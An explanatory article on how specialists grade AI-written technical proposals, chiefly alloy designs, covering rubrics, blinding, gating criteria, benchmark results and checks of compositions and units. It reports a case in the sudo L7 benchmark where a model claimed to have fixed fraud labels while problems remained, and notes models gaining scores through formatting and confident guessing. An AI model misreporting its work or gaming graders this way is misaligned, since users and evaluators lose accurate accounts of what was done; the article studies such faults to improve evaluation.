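# How experts grade technical proposals written by AI

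## What a technical proposal must show, and why fluent writing is not enough

A technical proposal recommends a specific design, material or procedure to meet stated requirements. A metallurgist might recommend a steel for an aircraft's landing gear, and a software architect might recommend a way to store hospital records. Readers use the proposal to decide whether the next step, perhaps a test melt or a prototype, is worth the money. Large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, can now produce such documents in minutes. Specialists grade these proposals partly to judge whether each one is any good and partly to learn what the model can do.

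Engineers broadly agree on what belongs in a proposal. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) describes design as devising a system, component or process that meets needs within constraints. The work includes developing requirements, generating several solutions, evaluating them against the requirements and making trade-offs, where improving one property makes another worse.

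A технical proposal must first state its requirements, and they have to be testable. *Technical Requirements Definition*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, gives the example of a controller that swivels an engine. The engineers begin with "Provide vehicle control", which nobody could test a design against, and refine it into requirements with numbers. The controller shall swing the engine by at most 9 degrees, give or take 0.1, and push with 40,000 pounds of force, give or take 500. In *Writing Good Requirements*, Hooks (1993) warns against words such as "minimize", because nobody can tell whether a design has met such a requirement.

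The proposal must then describe the design in enough detail for somebody else to build it. NASA's *Design Solution Definition* asks for exact statements of materials, dimensions and workmanship, and a plan for verifying the finished product. One of the chapter's sample questions for designers is whether they included the cabling. There should be enough detail for engineers to check the design against the requirements by analysis, estimate its cost and convince a review team that it is feasible with some margin.

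A specialist reading a proposal for a landing-gear steel looks for the strength and toughness the part needs, the exact steel proposed, and the melting and heat treatment that produce it. The specialist also looks for the expected properties and how the writer arrived at them, the reasons for choosing this steel over those already used in aircraft, and the tests that could prove the prediction wrong.

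### A design and the reasons for it

A design rationale is the recorded reasons for a design choice, including the alternatives the designer considered and why the designer rejected them. For example, a saucepan design might consist of a thin stainless steel body, a 5 mm aluminium disc under the base and a hollow steel handle. With the remaining dimensions, factory workers could make the pan without knowing why it has the disc. Stainless steel withstands acidic food and scouring but conducts heat badly, so a pan of thin stainless steel alone burns the sauce directly above the flame. The designer added the aluminium disc to spread the heat, because aluminium conducts heat more than ten times as well. Copper conducts heat better still, but the designer rejected it because it costs more and weighs more.

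A cook can ignore the rationale, but an engineer whose manager wants to cut the cost by ten per cent needs it, because without it the disc looks like the obvious thing to remove. The rationale also reveals the designer's assumptions. If the designer considered only gas stoves, a reader can point out that an induction hob needs a magnetic layer beneath the aluminium.

Hooks gives a real example from the requirements for a vehicle to bring astronauts home in an emergency. One engineer submitted a requirement that the vehicle return only when sea conditions were suitable, but nothing in the programme called for a water landing. The engineer had been working on a splashdown option and knew from the Apollo missions that rescuers could reach a crew only in certain seas. Asking why the requirement was there revealed the real concern, that the crew could not stay inside for long after landing. The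 corrected requirement set a time limit for getting them out, whether they landed on water or land.

NASA advises engineers to record a reason like this one as they write the requirement, because it is often not obvious later. For larger choices, NASA's *Decision Analysis* calls for a report that covers the criteria, the alternatives, the assumptions and uncertainties, and the final decision and the reasons for it. If a team recommends an option that did not get the highest score, it has to explain why. Such a report lets a reviewer disagree with a particular step, which is much harder when the document contains only a recommendation.

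### Why a composition is not yet a material

Alloy proposals are good for studying these faults because they can look finished when half the content is missing. The most noticeable part is the composition, which lists the elements in the material and the amount of each, in weight or atomic per cent. A composition is precise, but like a list of ingredients, it leaves out how to make the material.

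Heat treatment can change a steel's properties without changing its composition. When a bar of steel with 0.8 per cent carbon by weight cools slowly in a furnace from about 800 °C, the carbon separates out as thin plates of iron carbide between layers of soft iron, and a machinist can cut the bar. If the same bar is quenched in water instead, the carbon doesn't have time to separate and stays trapped in a distorted crystal. This makes the bar several times harder, but brittle enough to crack under a blow. Reheating it to a few hundred degrees restores some toughness but removes some hardness.

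Materials engineers describe a chain in which composition and processing together determine a metal's structure, meaning the arrangement of its crystals and phases, and structure determines properties such as strength. *Computational Design of Hierarchically Structured Materials* (Olson, 1997) extended the chain to performance in use and applied it to designing high-performance steels that had to combine strength, toughness and resistance to embrittlement by impurities. A proposal needs a separate description of the processing route, which is the ordered steps, with temperatures, times and rates, that turn a composition into a usable material.

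Pei, Yin and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Towards the holistic design of alloys with large language models*. They write that predicting an alloy's mechanical properties requires knowing its synthesis and processing history as well as its chemistry. They also note that many alloys that researchers design and make are never used in practice, and they want designers to consider manufacturing constraints and sustainability alongside properties.

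*Large Language Models for High-Entropy Alloys*, a 2026 review of alloys that mix several main elements in near-equal amounts, treats performance as depending jointly on composition, processing, microstructure and test environment, so the first two alone are not enough to predict a value. A change in any of the four can reverse a trend. Within one family of these alloys, corrosion results differ markedly with the test liquid, its concentration, the temperature and the state of the surface, so a predicted corrosion rate is of little use unless the proposal names the test liquid.

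Materials engineers treat a composition alone as an incomplete design. A foundry could make many different metals from the same list of elements, and a reviewer could not tell which one was supposed to have the promised strength.

### How a model learns the form of expert work

Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, describe three steps in training a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a hidden word from the words before it, using an enormous body of text that includes web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on example requests paired with good answers. Finally, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the first model is trained further to produce answers that would rank highly. Developers have since added training on problems whose answers a computer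 can check, such as mathematics and code, but an alloy proposal is not usually such a problem.

Models learn a lot of real knowledge from text, but the text mostly leaves out the work behind it. An engineering report may give a yield strength and omit the failed melts and discarded calculations, so a model can learn what sort of figure belongs in that sentence without learning how anyone obtained it. Pei and colleagues point out that researchers prefer to publish successes, and that the shortage of failed alloys in the literature can bias models trained on it.

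Scoring also encourages models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in a hard exam. If a blank answer earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns a mark, guessing is the better strategy, and most tests of language models work this way. They argue that the statistics of pre-training would produce some false statements anyway, and that this style of grading makes them persist. Human ratings can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training passes that preference on to the model.

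It is less clear how far any of this can be fixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a formal proof that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input, but also evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Because the proof covers all possible inputs, it implies little about how often a model will be wrong about steel. The evidence on uncertainty is more relevant to a grader, since it suggests that a model could flag its less certain figures if trained to do so.

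Giving the model tools also helps. *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of a language model working alone on alloys: it cannot check its proposals against an outside calculation, and it does not adjust its search in response to measured results. Models often invent property values under those conditions. The paper's remedy is a loop in which the model proposes a composition, calls a separate program to evaluate it, reads the result and tries again. The model's figures then have some analysis behind them, but the proposal still needs to record the source of each figure, because readers cannot otherwise tell a simulated strength from an invented one.

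### False, missing and unsupported statements

Topcu and colleagues' experiment shows what can go wrong. They took a document in which a human expert had set out the capabilities an unmanned military ground vehicle should have, and divided it into 52 requests. They gave these to three language models in three styles of prompt, then closely read the set of answers most like the expert's, which was indistinguishable from the original on a similarity measure. The models are old now, and newer ones may well avoid the cruder mistakes, but the faults still illustrate three different problems for a grader.

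A person with the right knowledge or a good handbook can show that a statement is false. For example, the model put the maximum price of one vehicle at $383 million, more than the price of an F-35 fighter, where the expert had put it at $0.6 million. When asked separately for the cost of buying and running the whole fleet, the model gave $25 million. Even a reader who knows nothing about military vehicles can see that at least one of the model's two figures is false, because a fleet cannot cost a fifteenth as much as one of its vehicles. This is a failure of internal consistency, the agreement among the statements and figures within one proposal.

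Omissions are hard to spot because there is no wrong sentence to mark. The researchers had told the model that the vehicle would work with a gunship overhead, so the expert set a ten-second limit for making contact with the aircraft. The model's answer on joint operations discussed data sharing at length but never mentioned the gunship. To catch an omission like that, a grader needs to have an idea beforehand of what the answer should include. Hooks recommends a checklist for the same reason, since people who concentrate on what a system does tend to forget its transport, its maintenance and the training of its users. An alloy proposal might similarly omit a cooling rate.

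An unsupported statement may well be true. The model specified that the vehicle should operate from −20 to +60 °C but gave no standard, analysis or operating plan to support the range. The limits could be sensible, but nobody can tell from the document, and a designer who accepts them may pay for heat protection that the vehicle never needs. The grader should ask where the numbers came from, rather than mark them wrong or credit them as results.

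One sentence can have more than one of these faults (the $383 million figure was both unsupported and false), but it is useful to distinguish them, because a reviewer who looks only for errors will pass an error-free alloy proposal that omits the heat treatment.

### Why specialists have to judge

Most design problems have no answer key like the one an examiner can use to mark a calculation. ABET lists conflicting technical issues and the lack of an obvious solution among the features that make an engineering problem complex. In alloys, strength often conflicts with elongation, which is how far a metal stretches before it breaks, because raising one tends to lower the other. Two metallurgists with the same brief could recommend different steels, one stronger and one more ductile, and both could be right. An answer key would have to list every acceptable design, even those nobody has thought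 of yet.

A formula that combines the properties into one score is of limited help. NASA recommends such formulas where possible, but cautions that a single measure can rarely capture every important factor, and expects the team to weigh things it could not quantify, such as robustness. Making and testing the material would settle much more, but that takes time and money, and the reader of a proposal is still deciding whether to spend them. Until the material is tested, the best available evidence is usually the judgement of an expert grader, a specialist in the proposal's field who scores it.

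*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations built from their own work. This work is also hard to grade automatically, so the study relied mainly on human graders from the same occupation. Comparing one set of deliverables took a grader more than an hour on average.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that graders use to score a proposal. One criterion might be that the proposal gives a temperature and a time for every heat treatment. Blinding means hiding from graders who or what wrote the proposal, so that their opinion of AI, or of a particular company, does not affect the score. In a pairwise comparison, the grader judges which of two proposals is better without having to score each one. Researchers can combine these methods and can use a language model as the grader. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a language model is given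 a rubric and compares an AI's work with an expert's without being told which is which.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different graders' judgements of the same work match. It matters more for technical proposals than for exams with an answer key. If one metallurgist passes a proposal and another fails it, the score depends on who graded it. Close agreement is reassuring, but it does not prove the graders right, since people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

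## Setting up the review: tasks, graders and scoring

The people who set up a review decide much of what it can find before grading starts. They write the prompt, choose the graders and their reading material, hide who wrote each proposal, set the time allowed and pick a scoring method. A mistake in any of these can make a bad proposal look good, and careful grading rarely corrects it.

### What the prompt asks for

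Suppose a prompt reads "Recommend a steel for the main strut of an aircraft's landing gear, with a tensile strength of at least 1,900 megapascals." A model replies with a composition, a predicted strength and a paragraph on cost, but no heat treatment. The grader cannot tell whether the model was unable to work out a treatment or left it out because the prompt did not require one. The grader can still reject the document because no foundry could use it, but the omission is weak evidence about what the model can do. Missing reasons are just as hard to interpret if the prompt required only a recommendation.

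Adding one sentence to the prompt removes the ambiguity: "Give the melting, forging and heat treatment, with temperatures, times and cooling rates, and explain which steels you rejected." If the heat treatment is still missing, the model has failed to follow a plain instruction. But the longer prompt also reveals half the checklist, so the reviewers can't learn whether the model would have included a heat treatment unprompted.

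To test how much this kind of help matters in GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42 per cent of the original length on average, removing hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse on the short prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Graders had rated 89 per cent of the full prompts as well specified, so the main results are for models given fairly complete instructions.

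Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, made the opposite choice. Their benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for AI models that write software, uses deliberately vague requests such as "Fix our password protection", because real requests are often vague. The rubric, which the model never sees, covers what an experienced engineer would do without being told. Heiner and colleagues keep the real criteria secret but published an invented example. In it, a user wants the software to acknowledge incoming messages even when it has failed to process them, so that the senders stop retrying. To meet the criterion, the model must either make sure that no failed message is lost or warn the user that some may be.

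That wording would suit an alloy review, where a criterion could require the proposal to give a heat treatment or else state that the promised strength depends on one the writer has not specified. Reviewers can also run the same task with a short prompt and a long one and compare the results. A compromise that takes less work is to name the reader in the prompt. "A foundry will make a test melt from this document" implies a processing route without listing its parts.

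A flaw in the task can cause a flaw in the proposal, even if the writer does nothing wrong. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which generates office tasks for training models, describes a supplier-selection task in which a summary document offered a discount that didn't match the shipment quantities in the other files. A proposal based on those files could contradict itself. To catch such problems, *WorkFactory* had another model attempt each task first and report anything that blocked it. In GDPval, experts reviewed each task five times on average, and one of them confirmed that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material supplied. For an alloy task, a metallurgist who had no part in writing the prompt could try to answer it, which would also produce a human proposal to grade alongside the others.

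### Who counts as an expert

The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants passed. Patwardhan and colleagues then recruited more people from the same occupations to grade the work.

Occupation is a rather coarse criterion for choosing people to grade proposals about alloys. One materials engineer may have spent twenty years on battery cathodes and another on aircraft steels. Even the second may know a lot about tempering but little about how hydrogen from a plating bath can crack a strong steel. A review of landing-gear proposals might need one person who has heat-treated strong steels, another who knows how they fail in service, and perhaps a third who knows what a melt shop can produce.

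Graders outside their speciality tend to fall back on what they can judge, such as the layout, the tone and whether the numbers look plausible, which a language model can imitate most easily. Some also reject a sound design because it is unfamiliar. It helps to let graders answer "outside my field" for a criterion, and to give each criterion to somebody who can judge it. At least one person should still read the whole proposal to catch contradictions between sections.

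GDPval's subject matter also differs from alloy design. It covers work that people can do on a computer, and leaves out physical tasks and those that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and seldom write down. Foundry work depends partly on such knowledge. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They instead cover fields where they expect the most capable AI to be most valuable, including materials science and hardware design. The best model they tested scored 12 per cent in November 2026.

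### What the graders have in front of them

GDPval's graders saw the request and its reference files. Heiner and colleagues give their grader, a language model, considerably more: the task writer's notes on the facts of the case, with file names and line numbers, and explanations of how to apply nearly all the criteria. The equivalent for the landing-gear steel would be data sheets for the steels already in use, a chart of strength against tempering temperature, and a note on which omissions would be serious.

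A model answer is riskier because graders may mark down sound proposals for differing from it. The explanation attached to the invented message criterion addresses this with a list of several acceptable solutions and an instruction to judge only the outcome, regardless of how the proposal reaches it.

Graders also need a way to check the proposal's sources. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, has a test of office projects that last several weeks, called AA-Briefcase. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the instructions for the test's automated graders. These graders see only the submitted work, so they are instructed to judge whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, and not to fail it because they cannot open the source. That is fair to the writer, but an invented paper with a plausible title and journal would pass. A metallurgist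 with access to a library can look the paper up, and should have the time to do it.

In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, one language model flags statements in the finished work that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. A second model reviews each flag and can dismiss it. If any serious error is left, the whole task scores zero. The check covers only facts about the case, not whether the law is right. A similar check on an alloy proposal could show that it had copied a strength correctly from a data sheet, but not that the data sheet applied to a bar as thick as a landing-gear strut.

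### Hiding who wrote it

Graders can sometimes tell who wrote a document even after the name is removed. Patwardhan and colleagues took identifying words out of the file names but did not change the contents, and they admit that graders may still have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Length can also reveal the author. If every human proposal runs to two pages and every model's to nine, graders will quickly work out which is which.

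Style can also affect the grade without revealing the author. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that models could gain points in GDPval through neat formatting and strong visuals without better content, and that this advantage disappeared in plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a better prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. The prompt included an instruction to check the work for correctness, but most of it was about fonts, cut-off text and looking at each page before submitting, and it added no knowledge of the occupations.

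Reviewers can set a page limit and a template for everyone, including human experts. They could instead have an editor rewrite all the proposals in one style, but an editor who changes "temper at about 300 °C" to "temper as required" introduces the fault that graders are looking for. Patwardhan and colleagues left style alone to preserve the original submissions. Whichever method reviewers choose, they should ask the graders at the end to guess who wrote each proposal. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed, and the reviewers can at least report it.

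A grader may also favour whichever document comes first, so the order needs to be random. Artificial Analysis randomly labels the submissions A and B in each comparison.

### How long they have

In GDPval, a comparison took over an hour on average. An expert grading a task for the first time spent 109 minutes reviewing a model's work, while a professional needed 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Grading can be much quicker when the document is short and the criteria are fixed. For example, experts grading recipes for synthesising materials averaged 23 minutes per recipe.

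Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a working year for one person, although graders who ranked several outputs together would have needed less time. The time this takes is the main reason researchers turn to automated graders.

If reviewers cut the time instead, graders will probably skip the checks that need a calculation or a reference book. Anyone can see in five minutes that a proposal has a section headed "Heat treatment", but checking whether that treatment would give the claimed strength takes longer. Reviewers should record how long each grader spent, because a grade based on ten minutes with a nine-page proposal may be unreliable.

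### Three ways to score

With a scale, the grader marks each criterion from 1 to 5. This shows where a proposal is weak and roughly how weak, which helps somebody improve it. But one grader's 3 may be another's 4, so the rubric needs to describe what each mark means. Averaging the marks is a bigger problem. Pearl's *Top AI Models Still Fall Short of Expert Judgment* (2026), a press release from a company that sells AI backed by human experts, reports scores on a five-point scale covering correctness, completeness, prioritisation and professional judgement. The best model reached 72.7 per cent overall, but that figure doesn't show whether it lost marks for false statements, omissions or poor priorities.

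Pairwise comparison avoids disagreements about what a score of 3 means. Graders who cannot agree on a proposal's score can often say which of two proposals is better, and a direct comparison can pick up differences too small to change either proposal's score. However, the better of the two may still be useless, and the result doesn't show what is wrong with a proposal unless the graders write down their reasons.

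A gating criterion fails the whole proposal if it is missed. It suits faults that no amount of good work elsewhere can make up for, and an invented case shows why. Two proposals recommend the same low-alloy steel for a landing-gear strut that needs a strength of 1,900 megapascals. Proposal A discusses the rival steels very well. On processing, it says that the foundry should quench the part in oil and "temper to achieve the target strength". Proposal B has a thinner discussion, but it tells the foundry to hold the part at 870 °C for an hour, quench it in oil and temper it twice at 300 °C, for two hours each time. A grader gives them these marks:

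| Criterion | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are testable | 5 | 4 |
| The composition is complete | 5 | 4 |
| Each predicted property has a source | 4 | 3 |
| The proposal gives reasons for rejecting other steels | 5 | 3 |
| The processing route is complete | 1 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **3.6** |
| **Gate: a temperature and time for every heat treatment** | **Fail** | **Pass** |

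Proposal A has the higher average mark, but a foundry can make the steel only from Proposal B. Proposal A doesn't give the tempering temperature, and tempering this kind of steel at 550 °C instead of 300 °C could reduce its strength by several hundred megapascals. Counting the processing mark twice would put B ahead, 3.7 to 3.5, but a proposal that also omitted the temperature and had slightly better marks than A elsewhere would still beat B. A gate would prevent this because high marks elsewhere couldn't make up for the missing temperature. In a pairwise comparison, a grader who thinks first about the test melt would choose B, but one who reads for the quality of the argument might well choose A.

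Averages hide failures in real benchmarks too. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the model that met the largest share of the AA-Briefcase criteria in mid-2026 met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

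A proposal that misses one gate gets the same result as a proposal that misses all of them. Each added gate also lowers the chance of passing. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each gate, and the gates are independent, it passes all six gates 0.9⁶ of the time, or 53 per cent. Harvey's legal rubrics have a median of 55 criteria, and Artificial Analysis requires a submission to meet every one. At 99 per cent on each, a model would pass 0.99⁵⁵ of the time, or 58 per cent. Real criteria are not independent, since a model that misreads the brief will miss several at once, but the calculation shows how a nearly perfect model can get a middling score. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports how often a submission missed only one or two criteria. An alloy rubric probably needs only a few gates, for the things a foundry cannot do without.

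### Pairwise comparison in practice: GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues showed graders a request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and asked for a ranking with detailed reasons. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the graders used detailed rubrics to decide which was better, so ranking and rubrics can be combined. In the original results from autumn 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

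Two experts grading the same work agreed 71 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. A tie against a win therefore counts as half an agreement, and two graders who each tossed a coin would agree 50 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. It may well be lower for today's models, which are much closer to professionals or ahead of them.

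A pairwise win rate counts every loss the same, however bad the losing work was. In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. About half the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the human's was better. About 29 per cent were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 per cent that were "catastrophic", a category for dangerous mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23 per cent, the new grader thought that GPT-5 should have won. Similarly, a proposal for a landing-gear steel that lost because its discussion of cost was slightly thin would count the same as one that lost because its heat treatment would leave the strut brittle.

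OpenAI now uses an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company's newest model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor. The original benchmark's 220 public tasks are now used mainly in GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs without human graders. At first a single language model judged every pair, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis now draws the judge for each pair from a panel of three models by different companies, which should reduce any bias towards one company's style.

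GDPval-AA also compares models with each other, whereas the original compared them with a professional. Artificial Analysis turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins for a model rated R₁ against one rated R₂ is 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 and the reference model is fixed at 1600, so Claude's expected share of wins against it is about 82 per cent. The next two models have 1857 and 1856, which is too close to rank the top three reliably, given a margin of error of about 26 points.

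Developers also use the ratings to measure the effect of training. Zeng and colleagues raised a small model's rating from 879 to 1565 by training it on a stronger model's work. This is a large improvement as rated by three AI judges. Unlike the original design, the current one can't show whether a nurse or an engineer would notice the same improvement.

### Gating in practice: sudo L7

The name *sudo L7* refers to a job level at some technology companies, where a level 7 or "staff" engineer is expected to notice problems that nobody mentioned. The benchmark has 60 tasks and 1,287 criteria, each covering a single point, and 374 of them are gates. Heiner and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, so a finding that models still fall short of expert judgement is good for their business. But they explain their scoring in unusual detail, which makes it easier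 to check.

Staff-level engineers wrote the tasks and gave most criteria one of four severities. The top two, "crux" and "critical", are gates, meaning that an attempt fails if it misses any criterion at those levels. The grading model reads everything the tested model did, runs its code, and marks each criterion as a pass, a partial or a fail, citing evidence for each mark. A partial counts as a miss. Because the grading model never sees the severities, it cannot mark a gate leniently to save the whole attempt, and researchers can change the pass rule later without regrading. A human review could do the same by not marking the gates on the graders' form, although an experienced metallurgist will guess some of them.

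Of the 374 gates, 54 per cent have no "functional correctness" tag, which marks criteria about whether the software works. Many of these gates concern whether the model checked its work, warned about a risk or reported honestly. In one task, a user wanted trustworthy fraud labels in a dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but failed because it wrote "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and what it could not fix without the real data. An average over the criteria might easily have favoured Opus. In another task, a user asked for a fix to a one-line typo, and the rubric covered whether the model noticed that releasing the fix could replace part of the live system.

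Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in November 2026, passing 52.2 per cent of attempts. Each task has about six gates, so by the arithmetic above, a model could get this score by meeting roughly nine gates in ten. The tasks are also harder than a random sample of engineering work, because each one started from a failure by a leading model. Because there are only 60 tasks, the margin of error is large. Heiner and colleagues put it at between 7 and 13 points, so the benchmark cannot separate Fable from the next two models, which scored 50.6 and 46.1 per cent.

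To test whether language models could be trusted as graders, Heiner and colleagues compared three of them with software engineers. Each model agreed with an engineer on 85 to 86 per cent of criteria, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85 per cent. These figures are limited evidence because they come from only five tasks and don't cover GPT-6 Sol, the model that actually grades the benchmark. Also, where the three models had reached the same verdict, both engineers saw it before giving their own, which could have increased their agreement with the models and with each other. When choosing the better of two attempts, the three models agreed with the first engineer on 14, 13 and 9 of 15 pairs, so similar agreement on single criteria did not guarantee similar agreement on which attempt was better overall.

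### Criteria that ask several questions at once

A rubric can spoil a well-planned review if its criteria combine several questions. Given the criterion "The processing route is realistic and well justified," one grader might answer no because the proposal gives no cooling rate, and another because the furnace temperature would melt part of the alloy. A third might answer yes because the explanation is good. The first two seem to agree with each other and disagree with the third, but they have found different faults, and all three graders may be right.

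Splitting the criterion solves most of this. The grader can judge separately whether the proposal gives a temperature, a time and a cooling rate for each step, whether an ordinary foundry could carry out the steps, whether the steps would produce the claimed structure, and whether the writer gives a reason for choosing them. Only the first might be a gate. Presentation should also have its own line, so that graders can reward a well-presented document there instead of under "technical quality". Artificial Analysis similarly compares analysis and presentation separately in AA-Briefcase.

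Graders can miss a conflict between parts of a proposal if each criterion covers only one part. A proposal for a new steel might give a complete composition, a complete heat treatment and a properly sourced strength, even though the steel could never reach that strength after that treatment. The rubric therefore needs some criteria about how the parts fit together.

Organisers can catch many of these problems with little effort by doing a trial run. Heiner and colleagues ran several models on each task many times, partly to see whether the rubric covered the models' answers and ranked them as an engineer would. For an alloy review, two metallurgists could grade the same three or four proposals and then compare grades. Where they disagree, the organisers should first ask how each of them interpreted the criterion, and rewrite it if they interpreted it differently.

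## Checking that the composition and figures agree

A grader can find some faults in an alloy proposal with a calculator, before deciding whether the design is a good idea. The grader first adds up the composition, checks the units, and compares the figures with any limits in the customer's request. Next, the grader calculates derived quantities from the composition, and then checks the claims that depend on them. The order matters because each check relies on the earlier ones. For example, the grader needs to know whether a steel's carbon content is in weight or atomic per cent before calculating how well it will weld.

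### An invented steel proposal

Here is an invented example. A customer wants a steel for the arm of an excavator. It needs a yield strength of at least 1,400 megapascals, yield strength being the stress at which a metal starts to stretch permanently. It may contain at most 2 per cent nickel, which is expensive. Mechanics will repair the arm outdoors, so they must be able to weld it without heating it first. A language model recommends this composition, in weight per cent:

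| Carbon | Manganese | Silicon | Nickel | Chromium | Molybdenum | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 96.8 |

The claimed properties are a yield strength of 1,500 megapascals, high toughness and weldability without preheating. The proposal specifies no heat treatment, a serious omission that checking the arithmetic would not reveal.

The figures add up to 101.0 instead of 100.0. The six elements other than iron total 4.20, which leaves 95.8 for the iron, so the model probably subtracted wrongly. But the figures would also add up to 100.0 if the nickel were 0.80 instead of 1.80. A metallurgist can tell which figure is wrong by recognising the steel. The six smaller figures match AISI 4340, a standard high-strength grade with about 1.8 per cent nickel, so the error is almost certainly in the iron.

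Totals are also useful when an alloy is written as a formula. In *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models*, Sundaram, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's older GPT-4o models to collect data from thousands of papers. The models often made mistakes with formulas such as Alₓ(CoCrCuFeMnNiTiV)₁₀₀₋ₓ. For x = 20, the alloy is 20 per cent aluminium and 10 per cent each of the other eight elements. A grader who checks that the model's percentages add up to 100 will catch many of these mistakes, but not one that swaps two elements.

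### Weight per cent and atomic per cent

Weight per cent measures how much of an alloy's mass comes from each element, and atomic per cent measures how many of its atoms do. To convert weight to atomic per cent, divide each element's weight by its atomic mass, then divide the result by the sum for all the elements:

aᵢ = (wᵢ / Wᵢ) / Σ(wⱼ / Wⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the element's weight, Wᵢ its atomic mass and aᵢ its share of the atoms. For example, 100 grams of a simple steel might contain 0.40 grams of carbon and 99.60 grams of iron. Dividing each weight by the element's atomic mass, about 12.0 for carbon and 55.8 for iron, gives 0.033 and 1.785, which add up to 1.818. Carbon therefore makes up 0.033 / 1.818, or about 1.8 per cent, of the atoms but only 0.40 per cent of the weight, because carbon atoms are much lighter than iron atoms.

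A foundry that read 0.40 as atomic per cent would add only about 0.09 per cent carbon by weight, less than a quarter of the intended amount, and the steel would be much softer after quenching. Adding up the figures would not reveal the mistake, since a composition adds up to 100 in either unit. Checking the manganese figure would not help either, because manganese atoms weigh nearly the same as iron atoms, so the figure is almost the same in both units.

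Sundaram and colleagues found that papers giving compositions in weight per cent were one cause of wrong entries in their database. People make this mistake too. *Tree Models Machine Learning to Identify Liquid Metal based Alloy Superconductor* (2025) describes cleaning a dataset in which some compositions appeared to be in weight per cent and others in atomic per cent. One alloy was listed as 75 per cent niobium, 7.5 per cent gallium and 17.5 per cent aluminium. The researchers treated these figures as weights and converted them to atomic per cent, which raised the aluminium to 41.5 per cent. But the original figures were probably atomic. Niobium forms a well-known family of superconductors with three niobium atoms for every atom of aluminium or gallium, and the original figures match that ratio exactly, with 75 per cent niobium and 25 per cent gallium and aluminium combined. If so, the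 conversion replaced a real superconductor with an alloy that nobody had made, even though the arithmetic was correct.

Knowing roughly how large a value should be often catches other unit errors. *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to collect lattice constants, the distances over which a crystal's pattern repeats. The output included values such as 0.319 ångströms, with firm assurances that they were right. Atoms in a metal are roughly ten times further apart than that, so the figures must have been in nanometres. It was harder to spot the mistake when the model gave a correct distance, in the correct unit, for small particles inside the alloy instead of the alloy itself.

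Once the units are settled, the grader can compare the excavator steel with the customer's limits. The nickel is under the limit of 2 per cent, and the claimed yield strength of 1,500 megapascals is over the minimum of 1,400. The grader can't check "high toughness" because it has no number. The grader should also check that the model's strength figure and the customer's limit refer to the same property. If the 1,500 were a tensile strength, which is the greatest stress the steel can carry before it breaks, the yield strength would be lower and might fall short of 1,400.

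### Carbon equivalent and the welding claim

When a welder joins two pieces of steel, the cold metal around the weld draws heat away so fast that the steel beside the weld can harden as if quenched. Hydrogen, often from damp electrodes, can then crack the hardened steel hours or days later. Preheating slows the cooling, which keeps the steel softer and gives the hydrogen time to escape.

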